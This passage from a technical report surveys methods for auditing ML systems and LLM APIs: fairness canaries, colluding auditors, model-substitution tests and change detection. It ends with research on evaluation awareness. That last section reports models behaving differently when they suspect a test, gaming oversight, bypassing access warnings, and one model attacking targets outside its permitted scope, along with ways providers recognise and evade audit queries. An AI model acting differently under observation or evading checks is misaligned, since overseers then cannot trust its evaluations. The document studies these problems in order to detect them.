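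For HateDay, the auditor would need about 5,250 canaries for a 95 per cent chance of detection. The gap being hidden was only 0.4 percentage points, so missing it might not matter much. The auditor would need only about 440 canaries for the same chance if it chose them all from the smaller group, where the provider can hide the gap with the fewest changes. A provider that moved its changes to the larger group would have to make 11 times as many. Godinot and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the provider must commit to its answers for the smaller group first.

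The protocol also assumes that the encryption is secure, that the regulator can make the provider take part, and that the list resembles the queries real users send. Otherwise, the provider could treat people on the list fairly and everyone else as before. The cryptography does not prove that the answers in the table came from the model that customers use. In a stronger version, the provider runs its model directly on encrypted queries, so no list is necessary, but this still takes a lot of computation and usually requires changes to the model.

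### Knowing roughly what the answers should be

An auditor may also detect manipulation from implausible answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of examples with correct answers. An honest platform will disagree with some of those answers, but one that disagrees with too many has probably changed its own.

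The audit fails if the platform knows the examples, because it can then look for a set of answers that is both fair and close enough to what the auditor expects. According to the researchers' first theorem, the platform will always find such a set if one exists, and if none existed, the auditor would not need an audit. Testing a platform on a well-known public dataset therefore gives little protection.

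If the examples are secret, the platform has to guess, and its safest plan is to change as few of its real answers as it can. The researchers calculate the chance of catching it by treating each possible set of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The auditor's correct answers are the centre of a ball of radius τ, and the auditor accepts any point inside it. Sets of answers with no gap between the groups form a flat plane at a distance δ from the centre. The platform's real answers are a point somewhere in the ball, and it cheats by moving that point straight to the plane. The auditor catches the platform if the new point is outside the ball.

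If the plane passes through the centre, which happens when the correct answers themselves show no gap, the platform always lands inside and the auditor never catches it. If the plane only just touches the ball, the auditor practically always does. In between, the geometry gives:

```
chance of catching the platform = 1 − (A + B) / W

A = integral of sinⁿ(θ) from 0 to arccos(δ/τ)
B = (δ/τ) × (1 − (δ/τ)²)^((n−1)/2)
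W = integral of sinⁿ(θ) from 0 to π/2
```

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues print A − B instead of A + B. This must be a slip, because their version gives a probability of 1.16 when n = 2 and δ/τ = 0.5.

δ/τ equals the gap in the correct answers when the groups are equal and the auditor accepts disagreement on a quarter of the examples. If that gap is 0.10, the chance of catching the platform is about 20 per cent with 100 queries and 98 per cent with 1,000.

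Those figures are too optimistic. The theorem assumes that the platform's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, and in a thousand dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. An honest platform would therefore already disagree with the auditor almost as much as the auditor will accept, so even a slight change to its answers would be detected. A more accurate platform could change its answers further without being detected.

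The experiments support this. The researchers tested models that use Minnesota census data to predict whether a person has a job, and models that use photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling. They simulated a dishonest platform by applying four standard methods for making a model fairer only to the answers that the auditor would see. The platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was nearly all of its unfairness.

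They then set the auditor's threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples. For smiling, the amount of unfairness the platform could hide fell to zero. In the other three cases shown, the platform could still hide some at every audit size. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight threshold. Where honest models differ more, the auditor has to accept more disagreement or risk accusing an honest platform whose model is merely mediocre. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that honest platforms always stay within the threshold.

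### Several auditors, some of them dishonest

Queries that come from many organisations are harder to single out than queries from one regulator. Hospitals, employers and charities could each test a model with their own cases, which are close to ordinary traffic and would look like it. They could not share confidential records but could share totals. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor reports only how many people from each group it asked about and how many of them got a yes.

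The auditors have to add these totals together before calculating the gap. Averaging their separate estimates can mislead them, because a hospital with few patients from one group would count as much as a hospital with thousands.

An auditor may be colluding with the provider, however, and nobody can check an auditor's totals without seeing the cases behind them. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors examined a language model that labelled comments mentioning Muslims as toxic far more often than comments mentioning Christians. The true gap was 0.23, and the test allowed at most 0.05. Adding two auditors who reported invented totals was enough to make the model pass.

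The researchers' defence, AUDITOPUS, splits the audit into rounds of 300 queries per auditor and compares each auditor's new totals with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor always draws cases at random from the same collection, so its totals should vary only by chance. The attacker the researchers have in mind keeps adjusting its totals to cancel out the honest auditors' findings.

Each report gets a suspicion score S, the largest number of standard deviations by which any of three figures departs from the auditor's past. The figures are the mix of the two groups and the share of yes answers in each. S cannot exceed 8, and the report then counts with this weight:

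```
weight = 1 / (1 + S)²
```

Suppose an auditor has reported yes for half of one group so far and now reports yes for 150 out of 150 people. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 75, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the new figure is about 12 standard deviations above that. S is capped at 8 and the weight is 1/81.

Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They added between 1 and 19 dishonest auditors to the 20 honest ones and counted how often an unfair model passed. They compared AUDITOPUS with two standard ways of resisting bad data, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging:

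| True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

The median and the trimmed mean do badly when honest auditors have very different cases, because they discount unusual figures even when they are true. AUDITOPUS is least reliable when the gap is smallest, because a slight error is then enough to reverse the verdict. With 19 dishonest auditors, the model with that gap passed in 20 per cent of runs.

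These results depend on the attacker changing its figures from round to round. An auditor that invents one set of totals and repeats it every time shows almost no deviation, so its reports keep a weight close to 1. An honest auditor's figures vary by chance, and the largest of three deviations is typically about 1.3, which gives a weight of about 0.2. The defence would then count the liar about five times as heavily as an honest auditor. Biswas and colleagues argue that a consistent liar gives up the flexibility it needs to cancel the honest figures. But a liar working for the provider could already know the true gap and might not need to adjust anything. Their experiments include only attackers that adapt. A check for figures that vary too little would catch a liar that repeats the same totals, but a more careful one could add random variation.

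The design also assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate, and that the provider answers auditors as it answers everyone else. Using queries from real organisations makes the second assumption more plausible, but that assumption is weaker if the model itself can detect an evaluation.

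## Checking that the installed software or model is the approved one

A tester who has a copy of the approved software, or a record of its answers, can check whether a product still runs that software, which is a narrower question than whether the product cheats. If the tester can read the installed file, the quickest check is to compare its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, with that of the approved file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash. But the file may be on somebody else's server, and He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that a dishonest cloud company could report the hash of the original model while serving another one. The tester then has to compare behaviour instead.

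### Learning what altered code does to a water plant

In *Learning from Mutants*, Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018) compared behaviour to check the controllers of Secure Water Treatment, a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that makes about 19 litres of drinking water a minute. Each of its six stages has a controller that reads sensors and operates valves and pumps. The control programs are simple, but nobody knows the exact equations that govern the plant, so the researchers could not calculate how the water levels should change under the approved code. Instead, they trained a classifier to learn this from examples.

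For reasons of safety and cost they worked on a simulator, which runs the same control code but models only the flow of water. They prepared the examples like this:

1. Run the approved code for 30 minutes from each of 20 starting conditions, and record the levels of five tanks every 5 milliseconds.
2. Make hundreds of altered copies of the code, each with one random change to one line, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or an "and" into an "or". Run these from the same starting conditions.
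3. Cut the recordings into pairs, each consisting of the levels at one moment and the levels 250 milliseconds later.
4. For each pair from an altered copy, run the approved code from the same starting levels. If it leads to the same result, discard the pair.

The plant behaves normally until the controller reaches the altered line, which may take some time. Without the last step, the classifier would learn to treat this normal behaviour as tampering.

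Of the pairs held back from training, the classifier recognised 99.3 per cent of the normal ones and 82.8 per cent of the abnormal ones. It needed varied examples to do this. Its overall accuracy rose from 63 per cent with 23 altered programs that visibly affected the water to 90 per cent with 62.

The simulator produces 200 pairs a second, so with an error rate of 0.7 per cent on normal pairs, a monitor that raised an alarm for every suspicious pair would give more than one false alarm a second in an untampered plant. A usable monitor has to assess many pairs together. In their tests of attacks, the researchers looked for a high share of abnormal pairs, generally above 85 per cent.

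They then made 40 new alterations, and the classifier caught 32. The other eight changed the water levels too little for it to detect. The researchers also simulated 15 attacks on the network that carries readings and commands between the controllers and the plant, and the classifier caught them all. In two of these, the attacker shifted a tank's reported level by only a millimetre a second, so nothing looked wrong until a controller reacted by operating a valve or pump.

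The score of 32 out of 40 makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers tested only alterations that had some effect on the water levels. When they prepared the training examples, only 91 of 700 alterations compiled, ran and had such an effect. An alteration with a rare trigger would probably have been among the other 609. The researchers also acknowledge that random edits may not resemble a skilled attacker's. The simulator gives exactly the same result each time, but real sensors are noisy, and a tank's level hardly moves in a quarter of a second.

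### Questions that a small change would upset

Chen et al. observed the plant as it ran, but a tester who can choose the inputs can look for ones that reveal a small change to the software or model. He et al. developed this idea for a customer who trains an image classifier and uploads it to a cloud company. The company might compress the model to save money, or an intruder might add a backdoor.

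Suppose a simple model outputs yes if w × x is at least 10, where x is the input and the approved value of w is 2. Someone changes w to 1.99. For an input of 8, w × x falls from 16 to 15.92 and the output is still yes. For an input of 5.01, it falls from 10.02 to 9.97 and the output becomes no. A tester who has the original model can work out in advance that 5.01 is the better test input.

A real network has millions of parameters, and the tester does not know which ones somebody might change. The researchers therefore measure how sensitive the outputs are to all the parameters under consideration:

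```
S(x) = sum of (∂y/∂w)² over every output y and every parameter w
```

Here ∂y/∂w is the rate at which output y changes as parameter w changes. A program starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase S, stopping before the picture is noticeably different. In the experiments, the researchers counted only the parameters in the network's last layer, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer.

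One picture may still miss a change. If a neuron is inactive for that picture, its output is zero, so changing a parameter that multiplies that output has no effect. The researchers therefore choose a set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible, each time adding the picture that activates the most new neurons.

These are the chances of detection when the cloud service returns only its best answer:

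| Tampering | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign reader that no longer recognises stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Image classifier compressed from 32 to 8 bits per parameter | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary photographs would have exposed the altered traffic-sign reader only 10.6 per cent of the time.

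The researchers got these percentages by drawing many sets of queries and testing them on the same few altered models. The percentages therefore measure how reliably the queries detect those alterations, not what share of all possible tampering they would catch. Each alteration also changed parameters that the network uses for ordinary pictures. The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described leave the network's answers to ordinary pictures unchanged, so sensitive pictures would not reveal them.

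The paper by He and colleagues also reports no false alarms, because the untampered classifiers they tested always gave the same answer to the same picture. Most language models that people use over the internet do not always give the same answer to the same prompt.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly at random, so an untampered model can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. The tester gets one set by running the published model and collects the other from the service being checked.

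The researchers measure how far apart the two sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

```
MMD = average k(r, r′) + average k(s, s′) − 2 × average k(r, s)
```

Here, r and r′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, s and s′ are two of the service's answers to it, and k measures how similar two answers are. The version of k that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

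Suppose the reference model answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers match in two word positions, and so do the service's two answers. The four pairs with one answer from each set match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, answers would be about as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD would be close to zero.

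Even if the service were running the reference model, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its outputs and the reference outputs would rarely be exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it can get by chance. One way is to draw both sets of outputs from the reference model a thousand times and calculate the MMD each time. The tester then reports a difference only if the service's MMD is larger than, say, 95 per cent of those values.

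With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting an alteration. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits, and watermarking, which adjusts word choice so that the provider can later recognise its own text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit parameters, but many users would not mind that change.

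In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published, and each test cost less than a dollar. The answers from one Perplexity endpoint differed from those of the Llama model Perplexity claimed to be serving about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose the connection and say that no company saw the results before publication.

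The test can detect a difference in answers but not its cause. A company might have compressed the model, reused stored answers or made a mistake in its settings. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the answers.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", services that resell access to other companies' models. At one of them, the answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones. According to the paper, passing would not have certified a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

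### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A provider could save money with less risk of being caught by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model, or by mixing in genuine answers when it suspected a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, try to avoid queries that form a recognisable pattern. They send each natural-looking question to the service only once and rank its answer among answers from a genuine copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If it runs a different model, the ranks tend to bunch together.

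Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, look for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The tester needs a copy of that model, which gives a probability for every token in the service's answer. The less probable a token, the more surprising it is:

```
surprise of a token = −log(probability the claimed model gives it)

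z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

If the model's own answers have an expected surprise of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprise of 78 has a z of 3.6. The test counts the answers with a z above 3.

An honest provider may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. This shifts the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces a few that stand out. The test therefore picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero before it counts the answers that stand out. For long answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, it raised an alarm if more than five of 200 stood out.

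The table shows the chance of detecting a provider that replaces Qwen3.8-27B in 10 per cent of requests. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and the long ones up to 400.

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 requests | Short answers, 400 requests | Long answers, 200 requests | Long answers, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
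| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative that is cheaper to run | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model from two hosts, so the difference must come from the hosts, either from their settings or from an undisclosed change by one of them. For the developer's version with long answers, the test did little better when the provider replaced a quarter of the answers, detecting the substitution at most 7 per cent of the time. More queries might not help, because the test misses any substitute whose answers look typical of the claimed model.

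An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. The researchers could not be certain that these endpoints were honest, because they relied on the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. They also simulated cheating by mixing real answers from the substitute models with answers from their own copy of the claimed model.

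Mei and colleagues report that the older tests, calibrated in the same way, never detected 10 per cent substitution in short answers with 200 requests. They had to adapt those tests themselves, and no independent group has yet repeated the comparison.

### Watching for the day a model changes

Outsiders have no copy of many commercial models, so they can only compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. Doing this every hour with hundreds of long answers would be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only 15 very short answers.

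They set the temperature to zero, so the model should always return its most probable token. But for some prompts two tokens are practically tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the answer varies. The researchers call these "border inputs". They work like the input of 5.01 in the earlier example, because even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie and the answer stops varying. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes very easy to detect if the prompt produces an exact tie and almost impossible to detect if it doesn't.

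Their method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each, and record how often each answer comes back.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record.

One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely answers will give the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. The chance that it does this for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. After a change that breaks all five ties, the model will repeat its answers for all five prompts every time. In practice the researchers average the differences over the prompts, since a change may leave some ties in place.

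The method was tested on nine open models that had been altered slightly, for example by further training or by adding noise to the parameters. Given an altered and an unaltered model, it would score the altered one higher about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At about that cost, the next best black-box method, a version of the test by Gao and colleagues, would score the altered model higher 61 per cent of the time.

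*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect as little as a single step of further training from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. But only some services reveal these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues still scored 87 per cent at detecting a single training step when they did not use them.

They also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for two more but could not confirm it.

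The method does not work for every endpoint. In a larger search, the researchers found border inputs for 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. The method also uses whichever model the service was running on the first day as its reference. If the provider had already substituted a cheaper model by then, the daily checks would show no change.

### How an honest provider can fail

Chance will produce some false alarms. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, run every hour, would wrongly flag an honest provider about 438 times a year. Gao and colleagues used a rate of 1 per cent and failed an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests found a difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 failures they found. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

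Differences in arithmetic can also set off an alarm. Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server handles at once. The same model may therefore give different answers at busy and quiet times. To allow for different levels of precision, Gao and colleagues compared each service with both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model and raised an alarm only if it differed from both:

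```
alarm if p₁ < 0.01 and p₂ < 0.01
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that chance would produce differences from each copy at least as large as those observed. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1 per cent whichever precision an honest provider uses. But it makes real substitutions harder to detect, because a service now has two ways to pass.

Providers can also choose settings that change how a model writes, such as a penalty for repeating words. Mei and colleagues calibrated their test on 16 to 19 such configurations. When they left penalties out of these configurations, the endpoint run by the developer of Qwen3.8-27B failed 26.9 per cent of audits with short answers, though it was presumably serving its own model. With penalties included, no honest endpoint in that experiment failed more than 3.5 per cent.

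One provider openly added its own instructions to every request. It failed 79 per cent of audits that used short answers and 99 per cent of those that used long ones. These failures are false alarms if the authority approved only the model, but if it approved the whole service, the test has found an unapproved change.

A service can also change by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A good test would flag such faults too.

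### When the provider recognises the check

A provider that keeps a copy of the approved model can answer any query that looks like a check with that copy and everything else with a cheaper model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) show in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the sensitivity that makes check queries efficient also makes them easier to recognise, and that a provider who exploits this can leave the tester worse off than if they had used ordinary inputs.

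Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send one-token prompts, which also don't look much like ordinary use. These prompts suit cases where a provider changes its model without telling anyone but doesn't try to hide the change from testers. If the provider does try to hide it, the ordinary questions used by Zhu and colleagues are safer, though they need more queries. Canaries and oblivious audits, described in the previous section, are other ways to deal with this problem.

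Controllers have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues assumed in their simulated attacks that the plant's log contained the true water levels, even when the attacker fed false ones to the controllers. An attacker who could also falsify the log might hide the effects from the classifier. An independent sensor would make the effects harder to hide, as a PEMS does in emissions tests.

### Identification numbers and permitted changes

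Regulators of physical products can often check the software more directly. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates, the software behind a type-approved system can carry an identification number (RXSWIN) that an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. If an update changes that software in a way that matters for the approval, the manufacturer must get the approval extended and assign a new number. It must also keep a register of the software versions behind each number, with data such as hashes for verifying them.

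This check takes seconds and does not depend on weather, traffic or chance. But the car itself reports the number, and someone who chip-tunes the engine could leave the number unchanged. A hash is better evidence if the inspector's own equipment reads the memory and calculates it. If the control unit calculates its own hash, altered software could return the approved value, just as a dishonest cloud company could.

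Even a genuine match proves only that the car has the approved software, which in Volkswagen's case included the defeat device.

The manufacturer of a medical device that uses machine learning may have good reasons to retrain the model on new data, and every retraining changes the hash. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their applications. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

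Under such a plan, a difference from the original model is no longer a violation in itself. Suppose a plan allows retraining as long as the device still finds at least 90 per cent of tumours. A fingerprint could show that the model has changed, but the tester would have to check the condition separately, on scans whose correct answers are known. If the device found 87 tumours out of 100, the result would be weak evidence of a breach, because a device that just meets the condition would find 87 or fewer about one time in five. If it found only 870 out of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

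## Machine-learning models that respond differently when evaluated

A machine-learning model identical to the approved version can still behave differently in tests than in use. Large language models can often detect from a conversation that someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They may then behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, but a model can develop this difference in a way that a car's software can't.

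### A learned tendency instead of a written switch

Engineers wrote Volkswagen's device as code, so Contag and colleagues could search hundreds of firmware images for it. In a language model, whatever responds to signs of a test is somewhere in the parameters set by training, mixed up with everything else the model does. The response is also less consistent than that of Volkswagen's device. A model's reasoning may mention a test in one run but not in the next.

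The cars had only a few official test cycles to recognise. Tests of a language model can use any text, but many share features that give them away. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has said that its stronger models more easily detect invented data, inconsistent replies from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Newer models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not, even if no developer has tried to beat it.

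A model can come to respond differently under evaluation without anyone intending it. Developers train models on large numbers of artificial tasks and reward good results, so a model may do better if it identifies what the grader rewards. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites research in which reasoning about grading and oversight emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from training meant to improve its abilities. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that such awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

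A developer could also deliberately train a model to recognise tests, and the outputs might look the same as if the model had learned to do so without the developer intending it. The difference would matter where the law depends on the purpose of a design element, as the defeat-device rules do on the English High Court's reading.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models which recorded tests and which recorded real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

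These scores, called AUROC, are the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose a model rates three test transcripts at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher rating in five of the six possible test-real pairs, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83.

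Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether an end user or a grader was likely to consume the output. Its rating was the share of answers that pointed to a test:

```
P(eval) = number of "evaluation" answers / number of questions
```

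The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest, and developers have released stronger models since.

A score of 0.89 means that the model puts about one pair in nine in the wrong order. A carmaker could not have relied on a test detector that made that many errors, but a tester still can't assume that the model will fail to recognize a test.

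The study also found two biases in this kind of measurement. The first comes from asking every model the same questions, as Needham and colleagues did with five questions chosen for GPT-4.1. This can lower a score by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions separately for each model. The second comes from which model produced the transcripts of real use. All six models in a comparison rated the real-use transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. If the real transcripts come mostly from one model and the test transcripts from another, a good score may partly reflect an ability to recognise writing style.

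Asking a model directly whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on how often it would recognize a test unprompted. A model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, but a model that can may never check during ordinary work. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

### How often models recognise a test unprompted

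Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can count how often the reasoning mentions a test. Apollo did this in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable release, using six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

Counting mentions gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also examines the internal state of its Claude models. An investigator with tools for reading that state reviews each transcript from an automated set of tests, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of recognising a test connect to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*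 (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the figures from Anthropic's reports.

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning that mentions an evaluation | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Same | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs of recognition, connected to a choice | 32% |
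| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same | 43% |

These figures can't show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are more aware, because the scenarios and counting methods differ. Within each company, though, the newer models mostly score higher. The system card for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed.

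### When recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore separates reasoning about grading or monitoring, which it calls "metagaming", from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. To detect oversight gaming, another model reads the written reasoning and judges whether reasoning about oversight led to the behaviour, though OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement can't establish cause.

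Anthropic's scale has a similar limitation. It records that recognition shaped a choice, but cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The direction matters because recognition doesn't always make a model behave better.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found in November 2026 that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use, Infobae reports. The test, called Respecting Warnings, puts an obstacle in the model's way, such as a message denying access, and the model succeeds if it doesn't try to get round it. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of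 real ones.

What seemed to matter was the model's guess about what the test measured:

| Purpose inferred in the model's reasoning | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions planted in the material | 22.8% |
| All runs | 46.1% |

The second guess would explain the failures, because a model that thinks a warning is a planted trick has a reason to ignore it. Some scenarios may also have been both harder and more misleading than others. The researchers caution that they could match test and real situations only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Still, an auditor who assumed that every model behaves best when tested would have misinterpreted these results.

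The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity contests. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the setting was a simulation, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the setting is simulated, those 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the permitted scope. The institute was still investigating when OpenAI published the card.

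Researchers with access to a model's internals can check more directly whether recognising a test changes its behaviour, by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that suppressing awareness of tests and related states made the model cooperate more with people trying to misuse it, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with this suppression, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. Such experiments provide better evidence of cause than a correlation does, although suppressing one pattern of activity could disturb others.

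### What a black-box comparison can establish

A black-box tester can change the parts of the input that make it look like a test, but can't suppress anything inside the model. The tester gives the model the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, runs each many times, and compares how often the model misbehaves.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with two of Anthropic's models. The task offered a tempting but improper shortcut, and one version began with an extra line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

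| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The comparison is good evidence that the line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour on this task. It doesn't show that the model would have recognised a test without being told, and the line might have worked as a reminder to behave. A third version, with a line of similar length about paying customers, could help separate these explanations. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

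Other models respond differently when told that someone might be watching. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside a value such as sympathy. They told the models either that somebody might monitor the answers or that nobody would. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models' compliance, averaged over 32 values, differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points between the two conditions. The wording of the rule varied with the value, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the value.

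A comparison that finds no difference is much weaker evidence. Fable 5.1's rate fell by only 4 points, but if each version had been run 100 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval would range from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 10. Differences in rare misbehaviour are even harder to detect. A tester would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent.

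More runs do not help if the model sees through the use-like version as well. If recognition is all-or-nothing and is the only thing that affects behaviour, then:

```
measured gap = real effect × (share of test-like runs recognised
                              − share of use-like runs recognised)
```

Suppose recognising a test cuts a model's misbehaviour by 30 percentage points, and the model recognises 90 per cent of the test-like runs and 70 per cent of the use-like runs as tests. The tester would measure a gap of only 6 points between the two sets of runs. If the model recognised both as tests equally often, the gap would be zero and the tester would miss the effect, however large it was. A car tester can at least drive on a real road, but a tester who invents both versions of a conversation has no real use to compare against.

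### Replaying real work

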